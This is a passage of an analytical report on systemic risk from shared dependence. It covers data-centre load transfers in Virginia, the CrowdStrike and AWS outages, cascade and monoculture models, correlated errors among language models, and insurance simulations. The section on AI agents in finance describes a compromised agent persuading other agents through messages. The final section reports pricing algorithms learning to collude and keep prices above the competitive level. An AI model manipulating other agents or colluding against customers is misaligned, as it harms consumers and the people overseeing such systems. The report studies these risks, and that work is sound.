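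On 16 July, six days before the larger transfer, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) ordered NERC to file enforceable standards by 31 December 2026 and to submit a plan for a second phase in March 2027. POWER Magazine's *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards for Data Center* describes this as the first time that large computing loads could become directly accountable under federal reliability law. Walton (2026) reported in October, in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, that the draft standards cover computing sites of 50 MW or more that connect at 100 kV or above. According to Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, NERC and PJM submitted separate proposals to FERC in November.

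NERC's first phase does not set a minimum for ride-through, the ability that failed in Virginia. PJM expects NERC to add one in 2027. Meanwhile, PJM has proposed its own rule, which would also apply to existing data centres after a transition, the American Public Power Association reported. PJM filed the rule on 16 November and cited the July event as a reason, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. Texas has had a ride-through requirement since 1 August.

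### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

Nine days after the first Virginia event, the security company CrowdStrike sent a small data file to Windows computers that ran its Falcon software. The file described suspicious behaviour that Falcon should look for. CrowdStrike often sent such files several times a day.

CrowdStrike's root cause analysis, published the following month, found that the crashes occurred because the new type of file had 21 input fields but Falcon supplied only 20 values. Earlier files of this type accepted anything in the last field, so Falcon never read a value there. The new file required a specific value, so Falcon tried to read a 21st value that did not exist. Because Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, this error crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking tool had approved the file because the tool was also designed for 21 values.

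Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million devices crashed, less than 1 per cent of all Windows machines. Airlines, banks and hospitals all relied on Falcon, so the disruption was much greater than that percentage suggests. Each machine received the same file directly from the supplier, so this was a common-cause failure rather than a cascade from one computer to the next, although flight cancellations and other effects could cascade from it.

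CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Recovery took much longer because many computers crashed each time they restarted, before they could download the correction. Staff had to start them in a special mode and delete the file by hand. On machines with encrypted disks, they often needed a recovery key first. About 99 per cent of Falcon's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days after the update.

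### The Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents computing power to other companies. Late on 19 October 2025, Pacific time, customers using its data centers in Northern Virginia began to lose access to DynamoDB, a database that many of AWS's own services also use. The servers behind the database still worked, but other computers could no longer find them.

In its summary of the event, AWS traced the problem to the automatic management of domain names, which computers look up to find a service's address. One program regularly writes a plan that lists the database's current addresses. Three copies of a second program, which run independently for reliability, apply the plans and delete old ones. That night one copy ran unusually slowly. While it was still working on an old plan, another copy applied a much newer one and started deleting old plans. The slow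 copy then overwrote the new plan with the old one, which the other copy deleted because it was out of date, leaving the database with no addresses.

The slow copy had checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, but that check was out of date by the time it applied the plan. The deletion also left the records in a state that the automation could not repair. Engineers restored the addresses by hand at 2:25 am, just over two and a half hours after the errors began.

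The outage continued because the service that starts new virtual computers relied on the database to track its physical servers. When the database returned, the service tried to reconnect to a very large number of them at once. Many attempts timed out and went back into the queue, so the service made no progress. AWS had no established procedure for this situation. Engineers limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the service, but full recovery took until 1:50 pm, 14 hours after the outage began. The robotaxis in San Francisco had overloaded their remote team in a similar way.

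Redundancy contributed to this failure. AWS ran three copies of the program so that the others could keep running if one failed, but the copies could also overwrite each other's work. An assessor who counted them only as backups would have missed that danger.

### The outages of November 2026

Seven large organisations in the United States had technology failures between 12 and 17 November 2026. The table lists the effects of these failures and the causes that the organisations or officials named.

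| Date | Organisation | Effect | Stated cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 November | Microsoft | Many users lost email for almost 24 hours | A dormant software defect, extra load and missing server capacity |
| 13 November | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | No departures nationwide for about four and a half hours | Incompatible network routers |
| 16 November | United Airlines | Delays to about 150 flights | An unspecified technology failure |
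| 16 November | JPMorgan Chase | Delayed transactions | A software bug |
| 17 November | Apple | Disruption to its App Store and other services | An internal update |
| 17 November | Marriott | Problems with signing in | An unspecified technical issue |
| 17 November | National Security Agency (NSA) | Problems with a classified internal network | Routine maintenance, according to the agency |

Microsoft gave the most detailed account. A fix from July contained a defect that could make servers stop responding under certain loads. ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* reported that the fix had run worldwide for more than three months without trouble, and that Microsoft's tests missed the defect because they used weaker machines and different traffic. About 15 hours before the outage, an automatic system moved traffic from Teams, Microsoft's messaging service, onto the servers that also handled email.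 Almost 14 per cent of their capacity was out of service at the time. When some servers stopped responding, software sent their traffic to the others. Over 80 per cent were unresponsive in less than two hours, according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Apologises for Massive Global Outage and Reveals Three Factors*. Servers that engineers brought back failed again under the waiting traffic. Repair would have been slow anyway, because each server needed five steps, including two restarts, according to El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened*.

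The FAA's failure also began with routine work, the replacement of an old copper connection with fibre at a remote site in Arkansas. MeriTalk's *FAA Investigates Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* reported that connection attempts flooded the network at a rate of 1,000 every four to five seconds and disrupted 17 of the 22 centres that control high-altitude traffic. The contractor, L3Harris, later blamed two incompatible types of router. WPXI's *Routers’ ‘incompatibility’ was cause of nationwide ground stop, FAA contractor says* noted that the company did not explain why 68 routers of the same model had been running without such problems.

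Some officials saw a connection with urgent security work. In October, researchers using AI had found serious flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and organisations hurried to install corrections. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that this patching had caused the NSA's outage. Senator Mark Warner went further and saw "good reason to believe" that the disruptions as a group were unintended consequences of efforts to make systems safer, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech outages are piling up. Could AI make them the new normal?*

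Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes an outage at the company, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. In December 2025, Cloudflare changed a security tool to shield customers from a newly discovered flaw. The change went out everywhere at once and interrupted service for 28 per cent of the applications behind its network for about 25 minutes.

But the published causes of the two largest outages of November 2026 do not fit this explanation. Microsoft's defect dated from July, three months before the PHP warning, and the company ruled out an attack and AI tools. In the FAA's case, a contractor was replacing a telephone-era cable. Clayton's account of the NSA outage is compatible with the agency's, because routine maintenance can include installing patches, but it rests on his word rather than on a published investigation.

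Officials said they had no evidence of an attack. Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the incidents completely unrelated, according to *Tech outage wave reaches US government, Trump says all is 'fine'* (2026). That claim was premature because investigators had not yet found the root cause of the FAA's failure. T.J. Marlin, the head of a technology company, called coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a common supplier, update or dependency, but offered no evidence of one. The Los Angeles Times' *‘It’s not fine’* (2026) reported that Herbert Lin, a cyber policy researcher at Stanford, thought a common agent very unlikely but could not rule it out.

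The probability of a cluster depends on how often such outages normally occur. If they occur independently and average one a week, the chance that at least one week in a year has six or more is about 3 per cent. If they average two a week, the chance is about 58 per cent. There is no agreed count, and any count depends on which outages are included. United's delays might have attracted little notice in a quieter week. Rob Karas, an official at the US cybersecurity agency, compared a week's outages with the previous 52 weeks and found them up only "a little bit", according to MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. However, he compared the number of outages, and the FAA and Microsoft failures stood out for their size.

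### What a single case can and cannot show

An investigation can prove that a path to failure exists. NERC's timings and its interviews with data-centre owners showed that one faulty line could instantly remove 1,260 MW of demand, a possibility an engineer could have dismissed before July 2024. A good investigation also shows where someone could have broken the sequence, such as by changing the number of voltage dips that triggers a transfer to backup power.

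One case cannot show how often the same path leads to harm, because that also requires counting the times when nothing happened. L3Harris had done the same kind of work thousands of times. If two large load transfers follow ten line faults, the risk per fault is 20 per cent, but if they follow a thousand, it is 0.2 per cent. NERC recorded two data-centre transfers above 1,000 MW in 2025 and many above 100 MW, according to Savalia. Such a register is a clear improvement on single reports, but calculating a rate per fault also requires the number of faults that data centres rode through.

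Investigators also choose dramatic failures far more often than slow ones. A nationwide halt to flights has a start time, obvious victims and an agency with a duty to explain it. The extra congestion from empty robotaxis has none of these, so a collection of incident reports would overstate the share of total harm that comes from sudden failures. The company responsible for a failure often writes the report on it. CrowdStrike, AWS and Microsoft had the best access to their own logs, but each had a commercial interest in how the public understood its failure, and outsiders can check only what the companies release.

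Hindsight makes the path to an incident look more obvious than it was. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of historical events. People who were told the outcome judged it more likely than people who were not, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know it. A reader of CrowdStrike's analysis can easily spot the mismatch between 20 and 21 inputs, but several earlier files with the same mismatch had worked.

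Engineers' first guesses during an outage help show how hard it was to understand at the time. When a faulty file disrupted Cloudflare in November 2025, its staff first suspected an attack. The network kept recovering and failing again, and the company's separately hosted status page coincidentally went down too, according to Computer Weekly's *Cloudflare contrite after worst outage since 2019*. In another outage, Microsoft took about three hours to establish that the problem was a shortage of working servers rather than a spike in traffic. Recording such mistakes alongside the correct answer helps the next team more than reporting the answer alone.

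### Why the 2024 review did not prevent a repeat

The first Virginia event was a near miss for the grid, and NERC drew sound conclusions from it. In its review, NERC warned that the danger would grow with the data centres. It advised grid companies to obtain models of how large customers respond to faults, study how much demand one fault could remove, and consider this when setting up reclosing. Yet on 17 February 2025, less than six weeks after the review was published, about 1,500 MW of demand dropped off the grid in the same area again. The transfer of July 2026 was about two and a half times as large.

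The advice went to grid companies, but data-centre owners controlled the settings and had no duties under NERC's standards. The owners also had little reason to see the event as a near miss, because their own records showed that their backup power had worked and their computers had kept running. Grid operators had coped too, which made the event easy to see as reassuring.

FERC relied heavily on NERC's investigations when it ordered mandatory standards, according to the National Law Review's *Could Data Centers Become the Next NERC-Regulated Entities?* (2026). But that order came two years after the first event, and data centres kept growing in the meantime.

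Fixing the cause of the 2024 event might not have been enough to prevent the 2026 one. If PJM is right that high voltage set off the second drop in 2026, more than a quarter of the load disconnected for a reason that had no reported role in 2024, and a ban on dip counting would not have prevented that loss.

Earlier events in Texas had a better outcome. Between November 2020 and March 2023, faults near one industrial site on the Gulf Coast led to eight drops in demand of about 400 to 700 MW each. Owens writes that the state's grid operator reported better ride-through after changes to the site's settings and controls. The operator could trace every drop to one customer, who could change the equipment. In Virginia, the load belongs to many companies, and none can tell from its own records how much load its neighbours will disconnect in the same second.

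## Evidence from mathematical models of shared dependence and cascades

A mathematical model can cover all of a region's data centres, or all of a supplier's customers, before anything has failed. An analyst chooses a few rules, such as how often each part fails and who depends on whom, and calculates the consequences. Much of the theory comes from banking. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, many reformers wanted regulators to assess the soundness of the whole system as well as each bank.

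### The regulator's dilemma

A bank lowers its own chance of failure by spreading its money over many investments. But if many banks spread their money in the same way, they hold the same investments and can fail together. *Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale and colleagues, 2011) studied this conflict with a model of bank failure. *A plan for better banking* (Harvard Gazette, 2011) summarised the problem by saying that making individual banks safer may make the financial system more dangerous. A regulator can let each bank make itself as safe as possible, or require banks to differ from one another.

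Firms face the same conflict when they choose a supplier. Suppose ten firms can each use supplier A, which is down 1 per cent of the time, or supplier B, which is down 1.5 per cent of the time. The two suppliers fail independently.

| | All ten firms use A | Five use A, five use B |
|---|---|---|
| Average risk for a firm | 1% | 1.25% |
| Chance that exactly five firms are down | 0 | 2.47% |
| Chance that all ten are down | 1% | 0.015% |

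The split raises the average risk but makes a ten-firm outage about 67 times rarer. Whether society gains depends on the cost of a ten-firm outage, C₁₀, compared with that of a five-firm outage, C₅. The chance that exactly one supplier is down is 0.01 × 0.985 + 0.015 × 0.99 = 0.0247, so the expected costs are:

- all on A: 0.01 × C₁₀
- five on each: 0.0247 × C₅ + 0.00015 × C₁₀

The split has lower expected harm when 0.0247 × C₅ is less than 0.00985 × C₁₀, so a ten-firm outage must do more than about 2.5 times as much harm as a five-firm one. Ten online shops that each lose a day's sales lose about twice as much as five, so expected harm is lower if they all use A. Ten hospitals could easily pass the threshold, because when only five are down, they can send patients to the other five.

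Banking models often express this with one number. *Contagion and Stability in Financial Networks* (2016) sets the cost of *K* joint failures at *K*^S, where S is at least 1. Doubling the number of failures multiplies the cost by 2^S, so the even split is better when S is above about 1.33. At S = 2, the best arrangement still somewhat favors the more reliable supplier, with six firms on A and four on B.

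Moving from B to A cuts a firm's own risk by a third, whatever the other nine do, so all ten may end up on A even if a split would be better for everyone together. One incentive favors the split, since a firm that stays open while its competitors are down can win their customers.

The danger depends on how far firms' lists of suppliers overlap, which a count of each firm's suppliers would not reveal. *Systemic risk from investment similarities* (Delpini, Battiston and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two funds that each hold three equal investments. One shared investment becomes worthless, and one fund sells everything, which pushes down the price of any other investment they share. The system loses 67 per cent of its value if the funds share only the worthless investment and 75 per cent if they share one more, although each fund is equally diversified in both cases.

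### How one failure leads to others

In the supplier example, firms fail together because they rely on the same company. The simplest model of a cascade instead assumes that each failure causes R further failures on average. One initial failure then causes R others, those cause R² more, and so on. For R below 1, the expected total, including the initial failure, is:

1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1/(1 − R)

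The total is 2 failures at R = 0.5, 10 at 0.9, and 20 at 0.95. A small increase in R adds far more failures when R is close to 1 than when it is low. An analyst who knows only that R lies between 0.85 and 0.95 must allow for about 7 to 20 failures.

Cascades also vary widely in size around the average. If the number of failures that each failure directly causes follows a Poisson distribution, the usual choice for counts of independent events, about 41 per cent of cascades at R = 0.9 stop after the initial failure. A few very large cascades raise the average to 10 failures, and the standard deviation is 30.

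Above R = 1 the formula no longer applies, and a cascade can spread until nothing is left that it can break. Many cascades still end early by chance. At R = 1.5, again with a Poisson distribution, about 42 per cent do. An operator whose last two incidents ended early therefore has little evidence that R is below 1.

Treating R as constant is a strong assumption. In Dominion's timeline of the July 2026 load transfer in Virginia, the second drop in demand was 0.37 times the size of the first. If the first caused the second, a constant R would imply a third drop of about 400 MW, but the timeline shows only two drops. In other systems, such as a group of overloaded servers, R rises as the cascade continues.

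### Why a network can survive small shocks and fail under large ones

In 2002 the sociologist Duncan Watts proposed a model in which R is not fixed in advance. Each member of a network fails once the share of its neighbours that have failed reaches a threshold. If the threshold is one third, a firm with three partners fails as soon as one of them does, while a firm with ten survives until four have failed. Well-connected firms therefore stop most small cascades. But if four partners do fail, the firm with ten fails too, which raises the share of failed partners for each of the remaining six. In Watts's densely connected networks, most shocks died out, but a rare one could spread through almost the whole network.

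Arrangements for sharing losses have the same weakness. Suppose ten firms can each absorb a loss of 10, and one of them suffers a loss of 50. That firm fails if it bears the loss alone, but if all ten share it equally, each loses 5 and all survive. With a loss of 150, only one firm fails without sharing, but with sharing each firm loses 15 and all ten fail. Sharing therefore leads to fewer failures on average only if fewer than one in ten losses are the larger size.

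Loepfe, Cabrales and Sánchez (2013), in *Towards a Proper Assignment of Systemic Risk*, simulated this trade-off in networks of financial firms that hold parts of each other's assets. They drew most shocks from a distribution in which very large shocks are uncommon, and the rest from a "fat-tailed" distribution in which they are much more frequent. In random networks, adding links reduced the average number of failures when less than about 2 per cent of shocks came from the fat-tailed distribution, and increased it when the share was higher.

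This result depends partly on the model's assumption that the largest possible shock bankrupts every firm connected to its source, so dense networks are bound to do badly once such shocks are common enough. The 2 per cent figure also applies only to one kind of network and one pair of distributions. It is safer to conclude that the best number of links depends on how often very large shocks occur. That frequency is hard to estimate from records, because a few calm years may contain no such shocks.

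Buffers affected the results more than any other factor. When firms held capital of about 10 per cent, the highest number of failures fell by half. Dividing the network into groups with few links between them also helped in networks with a moderate number of links. It made no difference in very dense networks, because the groups were effectively connected anyway.

### One action's share of a collective harm

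An assessor examining a single automated action also needs to know how much of a collective harm to attribute to it. One more request to a remote support team or one more fridge on a street seems to make no difference by itself.

Suppose a loss L occurs when the number of actions reaches an unknown threshold, which is equally likely to be any number from 1 to N. Each action then has a 1 in N chance of triggering the loss, so its expected loss is L/N. If the loss is £1 million and N is 10,000, the expected loss is £100 per action, which adds up to the full £1 million over 10,000 actions. An automated step that saves its user £30 therefore has an expected cost to society greater than its benefit, even though 9,999 out of 10,000 such steps do no harm.

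The argument assumes that nobody knows where the threshold is. If engineers know that the system can absorb the first 6,000 actions, those actions carry no expected loss, and each of the remaining 4,000 carries an expected loss of £250. If the threshold is known to be exactly 8,000, the 3,000th action is harmless and the 8,000th costs the full £1 million. If an operator knows the threshold but not how many actions others will take, the expected loss from its own action is L multiplied by the chance that the action will be the 8,000th.

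Many harms grow gradually, and each action's share of the harm then depends on its timing. In the invented robotaxi queue, an extra request on a normal day delays almost nobody. In the blackout, the backlog lasts 32 minutes. An extra request at the start takes one second of staff time, which delays each of the next 1,920 requests by one second, or 32 minutes in total. Near the end of the backlog, an extra request delays almost nobody. Dividing the total waiting time by the number of requests gives five minutes each, which is useful for splitting a bill but would mislead an engineer deciding which requests to prevent.

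### When a more accurate algorithm makes decisions worse

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) shows that monoculture can do harm even without the usual concern, a single fault that affects every user at once. In its model, two firms each hire one person from the same candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own reviewer or with an algorithm that is more accurate but gives both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate who is still available.

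In Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, two firms hire in turn from the same candidates, and each ranks them using either a shared algorithm or its own reviewer. If both use the algorithm, the second firm gets the algorithm's second choice, and any mistake in the ranking affects both hires. A separate reviewer would assess the remaining candidates independently. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under two conditions, there is always an algorithm that is more accurate than the reviewers and that both firms will choose, even though they would hire better people in total if neither used it. One condition is that when two independent rankings disagree about the best candidate, a ranking's first choice is still better on average than its second. The other is that the firm hiring second does better when its rival's ranking is less accurate.

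A small example with three candidates, worth 2, 1 and 0, shows the incentives. Rankings follow the Mallows model, in which each wrongly ordered pair makes a ranking less likely, by a factor of 2 for the reviewers and 2.2 for the algorithm. A reviewer then ranks the best candidate first 57 per cent of the time, and the algorithm 60 per cent. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

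| The firm uses | Rival uses its own reviewer | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own reviewer | 1.241 | 1.227 |
| The shared algorithm | 1.282 | 1.239 |

The algorithm is the better choice whatever the rival does. Both firms therefore adopt it and get 1.239 each, slightly less than the 1.241 each would get if both kept their reviewers.

The loss is 0.2 per cent and occurs only if the algorithm's factor lies between about 2.14 and 2.22. With a better algorithm, both firms gain by sharing it. The losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's examples are also modest, about 4 per cent in one case and less than 0.2 per cent in another with three firms. Under a different standard model of ranking errors, sharing has no effect. Kleinberg and Raghavan warned that such harm could be hard to notice, because it can persist at a low level without disruption.

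In *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture*, Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved that self-interested firms achieve at least half the value of the best possible arrangement. (This is Robert Kleinberg, not the Jon Kleinberg of the 2021 paper.) Their proof compares the people hired in the best arrangement with those the firms actually hire. If other firms that choose earlier take at least half of the value of the best hires, society has already obtained that half. Otherwise, firms could get more than half by switching to the methods they use in the best arrangement. They have no incentive to switch, so they must already be doing at least as well.

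The bound holds for any number of firms and algorithms, but only if each ranking is more likely to order two candidates correctly than wrongly. A systematic bias against one group could violate that condition, and without it the loss has no limit. The bound covers only the value of the people hired, so it excludes the harm from an outage that stops every firm's hiring at once.

### Doubts about the case against monoculture

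Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate the problem. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) examines three objections, mostly as they apply to hiring.

The best-known objection to a shared algorithm is that it could shut the same person out of every job. Hedden and Raghavan reply that with 100 candidates and 90 jobs, ten people go without a job under any system. A candidate rejected by one firm can still be hired by another, because the runner-up at the first firm may be the top remaining candidate at the next. Even when firms use different algorithms, a candidate whom they all rank second can end up without a job if each firm has a different favourite.

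This reply works where the number of places is fixed, but many automated actions have no such limit. Suppose ten banks use software that wrongly blocks 1 customer in 100. If they all use the same software, 1 customer in 100 loses access to all ten banks, whereas almost nobody does if the banks' errors are independent. Hedden and Raghavan object that such a fixed cutoff assumes more jobs when firms use different algorithms. That assumption is reasonable for bank accounts, because one customer's account does not prevent another customer from having one. They acknowledge that a shared algorithm can exclude more people where places are unlimited, giving film awards as an example, but they expect competition to soften the effect.

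Another objection is that a single algorithm makes cheating easier, because everyone can target it. Hedden and Raghavan find that it could make cheating easier or harder, since a candidate facing many algorithms might study one firm's algorithm and ignore the rest.

Replacing several independent assessments with one shared algorithm loses information, and separate algorithms may try options that a shared one would ignore. In one model of this problem, people choose between two options of unknown quality, and each person picks the one with the better record so far. A good option with an unlucky start may never get another try. Dividing people into groups that keep separate records gives the good option several chances. It can be proved that, over a long enough period in this model, a single shared record is more likely than separate records to leave society wrong about which option is better.

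Hedden and Raghavan propose an "ensemble" as a remedy, which combines many algorithms into one. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared the average of all the separate assessments made the best hires. Firms with separate assessments came close behind, and firms that shared one ordinary algorithm did worst. Hedden and Raghavan admit that collecting all those assessments may be impractical. An ensemble would also not protect firms from outages. If ten firms replace ten algorithms with one combined service, they may make better decisions, but they would all stop work when the service fails.

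### An application to AI agents in finance

Economists have begun to apply these ideas to AI agents, which take actions such as making payments as well as producing text. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) models a fleet of agents built on the same AI model. Nagaraj and Lee both work in the US Federal Reserve System, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.

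They divide each agent's harm into a part of its own and a part from a shared shock, such as a fault in the common model. The shock has probability *p* and costs M per agent, and the agents' separate harms average μ. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, for example the worst 1 per cent. As the fleet grows, the separate harms average out, but the expected shortfall per agent never falls below:

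M*p*/0.01 + μ

If M is 100, *p* is 0.5 per cent and μ is 1, the average loss per agent is 1.5, but the expected shortfall per agent approaches 51 as the number of agents grows. Without the shared shock, it would approach 1. The beta-factor model of backup parts has a similar lower limit.

Nagaraj and Lee model contagion between agents using a version of R, calculated by multiplying the number of other agents each agent can reach by the chance that a problem passes along each link. They add a second route, in which a compromised agent persuades others through ordinary messages without exploiting any technical flaw. Under a condition they state, the R values for the two routes can be added. Suppose an agent has 10 technical links, each with a 6 per cent chance of transmission, so R is 0.6 and the expected total is 2.5 failures. If it can also send messages to 15 agents, each with a 2 per cent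 chance of acting on them, R rises to 0.9 and the expected total to 10. A security review of only the technical links would miss three-quarters of the expected failures.

They also find that agents built on different models can still create a shared risk if the agents copy one another more under stress.

Nagaraj and Lee conclude that regulators should limit dependence on any single model in advance, because monitoring cannot remove the shared risk. Their argument is strongest for irreversible harm, but there they explicitly assume that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. That assumption is doubtful for a bank that holds large payments until a person approves them. They call their numbers illustrative and leave estimating real ones as an open problem. They identify which quantities a regulator should measure but do not estimate how likely a crisis is.

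### Testing independence and filling in missing links

The two-supplier example assumed that A and B fail independently. If both instead rent servers from the same cloud company, and half of A's outages also take down B, the chance that all ten firms are down rises from 0.015 to 0.5 per cent. The split is then worthwhile only if a ten-firm outage costs more than three times as much as a five-firm one, up from 2.5 times. If 80 per cent of A's outages also hit B, the required ratio rises to 4.5. If all of them do, the split has no benefit. A contract with a second supplier does not show which of these cases applies.

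Hedden and Raghavan similarly criticise the models that favour diverse algorithms for treating errors as independent, when human reviewers share biases and developers often train algorithms on overlapping data. Researchers can at least test for independence by giving several language models the same questions and counting the mistakes they share.

*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines how far a developer can make errors independent. If one model has probability *q* of misjudging a person, *t* models trained on separate samples of data all misjudge that person with probability *q*^t. Training several models on the same sample helps only when the error comes from random choices during training. It cannot help if the sample contains nobody from a small group the person belongs to. If that group makes up 1 in 1,000 of the population, a random sample of 1,000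 people misses it 37 per cent of the time, and a sample of 5,000 misses it less than 1 per cent of the time. Ten companies that built different models from the same sample of 1,000 could therefore all reject the same qualified applicants from the missing group.

Models of cascades also require data on who depends on whom, which firms rarely publish. *Quantifying the Impact of Leveraging and Diversification on Systemic Risk* (2013) says that data on banks' claims on one another and their common assets is mostly confidential, so it cannot be obtained for a system of many banks. Researchers often use random networks instead, but Loepfe and colleagues note that real ones are usually much more uneven. A network with few links is not necessarily safe. They cite a bank network with only 3 per cent of the possible links, in which trouble starting anywhere could still reach 97 per cent of the banks.

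A model can sometimes give reliable results even when data on individual links is missing. *A dynamic approach merging network theory and credit risk techniques* inferred individual loans from each bank's total lending to and borrowing from other banks, and found that the results depended only weakly on which network was inferred. That finding applies to one model of bank lending, but analysts in other fields can run the same check by generating many networks that fit the known totals and running their model on each. If the expected number of failures stays about the same, they can manage without the missing data. If it varies widely, for example from 3 to 300, they can identify which links cause the variation and ask the companies about those.

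## Evidence from experiments and simulations

The supplier examples in the previous section assumed that failures were independent, or shared to a stated degree, and calculated the consequences. Experiments can test such assumptions. Experimenters can also run the same system many times and change only one thing, such as the number of risk models that insurers use, which isolates a cause far better than an accident report can. But they also decide who takes part, how many take part and what they are rewarded for, and several of the results below depend heavily on those decisions.

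### Shared mistakes in language models

A company that uses one language model to do a task and another developer's model to check the work is relying on the two to make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistakes, using answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. It looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, because two good models agree on most questions by being right.

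| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, average pair | Expected if wrong answers were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

In a third test, 20 models scored 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job description, and their scores also tended to differ from human ratings in the same direction.

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the rate of agreement was about 7 percentage points higher for two models from the same company and 8 points higher for two with the same base architecture. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even when they came from different companies. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than the developer did. This complicates a firm's choice of a second supplier, because the two best models on the market may also be the most likely to fail together. A list of suppliers would not show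 every link either. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

They then simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.75²⁰, or 0.3 per cent, would get no interview anywhere. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent got none, though some of those people may have been a poor fit for the job. In a second version, each firm filled one post and applicants chose among their offers. Those who found work got jobs they liked better when all firms used the same model, because the favoured candidates had more offers. The newest models in these hiring tests date from 2024.

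### How the baseline changes the answer

*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises the main objection to that study, which Nikhil Garg also worked on. It argues that nobody can say models agree "too much" without first deciding how much agreement to expect from independent models.

Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. If the questions are equally hard and the models err independently, the expected number of questions both get wrong is 0.3 × 0.3 × 100 = 9. Now suppose that 50 questions are easy, so each model gets 90 per cent of them right, and 50 are hard, so each gets half of them right. Each model still scores 70 and still errs independently on each question, but the expected number of shared errors is 50 × 0.1² + 50 × 0.5² = 13. An analyst who counts 13 shared errors and assumes equal difficulty will therefore report 44 per cent more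 than expected, although the variation in difficulty explains the whole excess.

Tempting wrong answers have the same effect on the measure that Kim and colleagues used. If a question has three wrong answers and one of them accounts for three-quarters of all mistakes, two independent models that both err will choose the same wrong answer 59 per cent of the time, close to the 60 per cent observed on Helm.

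When Jo and colleagues controlled for question difficulty in the real data, most of the excess correlation on Helm disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. However, they had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers, which can hide correlation. If ten copies of one model all miss the same 30 questions out of 100, this method will rate those 30 as impossible and the other 70 as trivial, and it will show no excess agreement among the ten identical models. Consistent with this, OpenAI's models showed little correlation when analysed alone, and more as Jo and colleagues added other companies' models to the comparison.

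The results do not show whether the HELM models are independent or too similar to reveal their dependence. The Hugging Face models are more varied, and they showed some monoculture, clustering by developer and family rather than by subject.

For systemic risk, the raw number of shared failures matters first. If every bank's software wrongly rejects the same customer, that customer cannot open an account, whether the cause is a common supplier or an unusually difficult case. The baseline matters for choosing a remedy, because a second supplier helps if the failures come from shared design but does little if every model on the market gets the case wrong.

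### An insurance industry with one to four risk models

Insurers also choose among outside vendors for the models they use to estimate losses from hurricanes and earthquakes, and EU rules that require certified models may push them towards the same few vendors. In surveys of firms in Bermuda, the share relying on a single vendor's model rose from 39 per cent in 2011 to 59 per cent in 2017. *A simulation of the insurance industry* (Heinrich, Sabuco and Farmer, 2021) examined how such reliance might affect the whole sector.

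Heinrich and colleagues simulated a world with 20,000 properties in four regions. Insurers sell cover, hold capital against the losses their risk model predicts, and go bankrupt if a catastrophe costs more than they have. Each of the four risk models underestimates the danger in one region and overestimates it in the other three, so the models are equally good on average. The simulation ran 400 times for each number of models in use, from one to four, with the same catastrophes repeated in each setting. The table shows the number of events in which more than 10 per cent of firms defaulted. Reinsurance is insurance that insurers buy for themselves.

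| Risk models in use | With reinsurance | Without reinsurance | With reinsurance, half the safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,212 | 4,385 | 22,486 |
| 2 | 3,013 | 2,453 | 16,137 |
| 3 | 1,981 | 1,686 | 12,419 |
| 4 | 1,561 | 1,229 | 10,323 |

Moving from one model to four cut these large events by 63 per cent in the standard case. The total number of bankruptcy events hardly changed, so using more models made failures smaller but not less frequent. With one model, every firm holds too little capital against the same region, so a disaster there hits them all. Unpaid claims followed a similar but weaker pattern. The number of properties without cover halved, and premiums changed by less than 1 per cent.

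The last column supports the finding of Loepfe and colleagues that buffers matter most. Halving the safety margin caused so many large failures that an industry with four models did worse than one with a single model and the full margin. A regulator who encouraged diversity but allowed capital requirements to weaken could easily make the industry more fragile.

Heinrich and colleagues simulate a world they call "entirely hypothetical", in which each risk model errs in a different region. This favours diversity, because every added model makes a different mistake. Real vendors may use the same historical records and underestimate the same hurricanes, in which case a fourth model would help less. The simulation shows how strongly diversity could protect an industry if the models' errors differ. Whether real models' errors differ has to be measured separately, and that measurement has the same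 baseline problem as for language models.

### Agents that set prices

In the insurance simulation, each firm follows programmed rules. Other experiments test how AI agents with an ordinary goal affect one another. Pricing is the best-studied case, since two sellers can both charge customers more if neither undercuts the other.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) reported that simple learning programs came to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. When one program cut its price, its rival charged low prices for a period, then gradually returned to high ones. Such programs need long and costly training, so many doubted that firms would use them this way.

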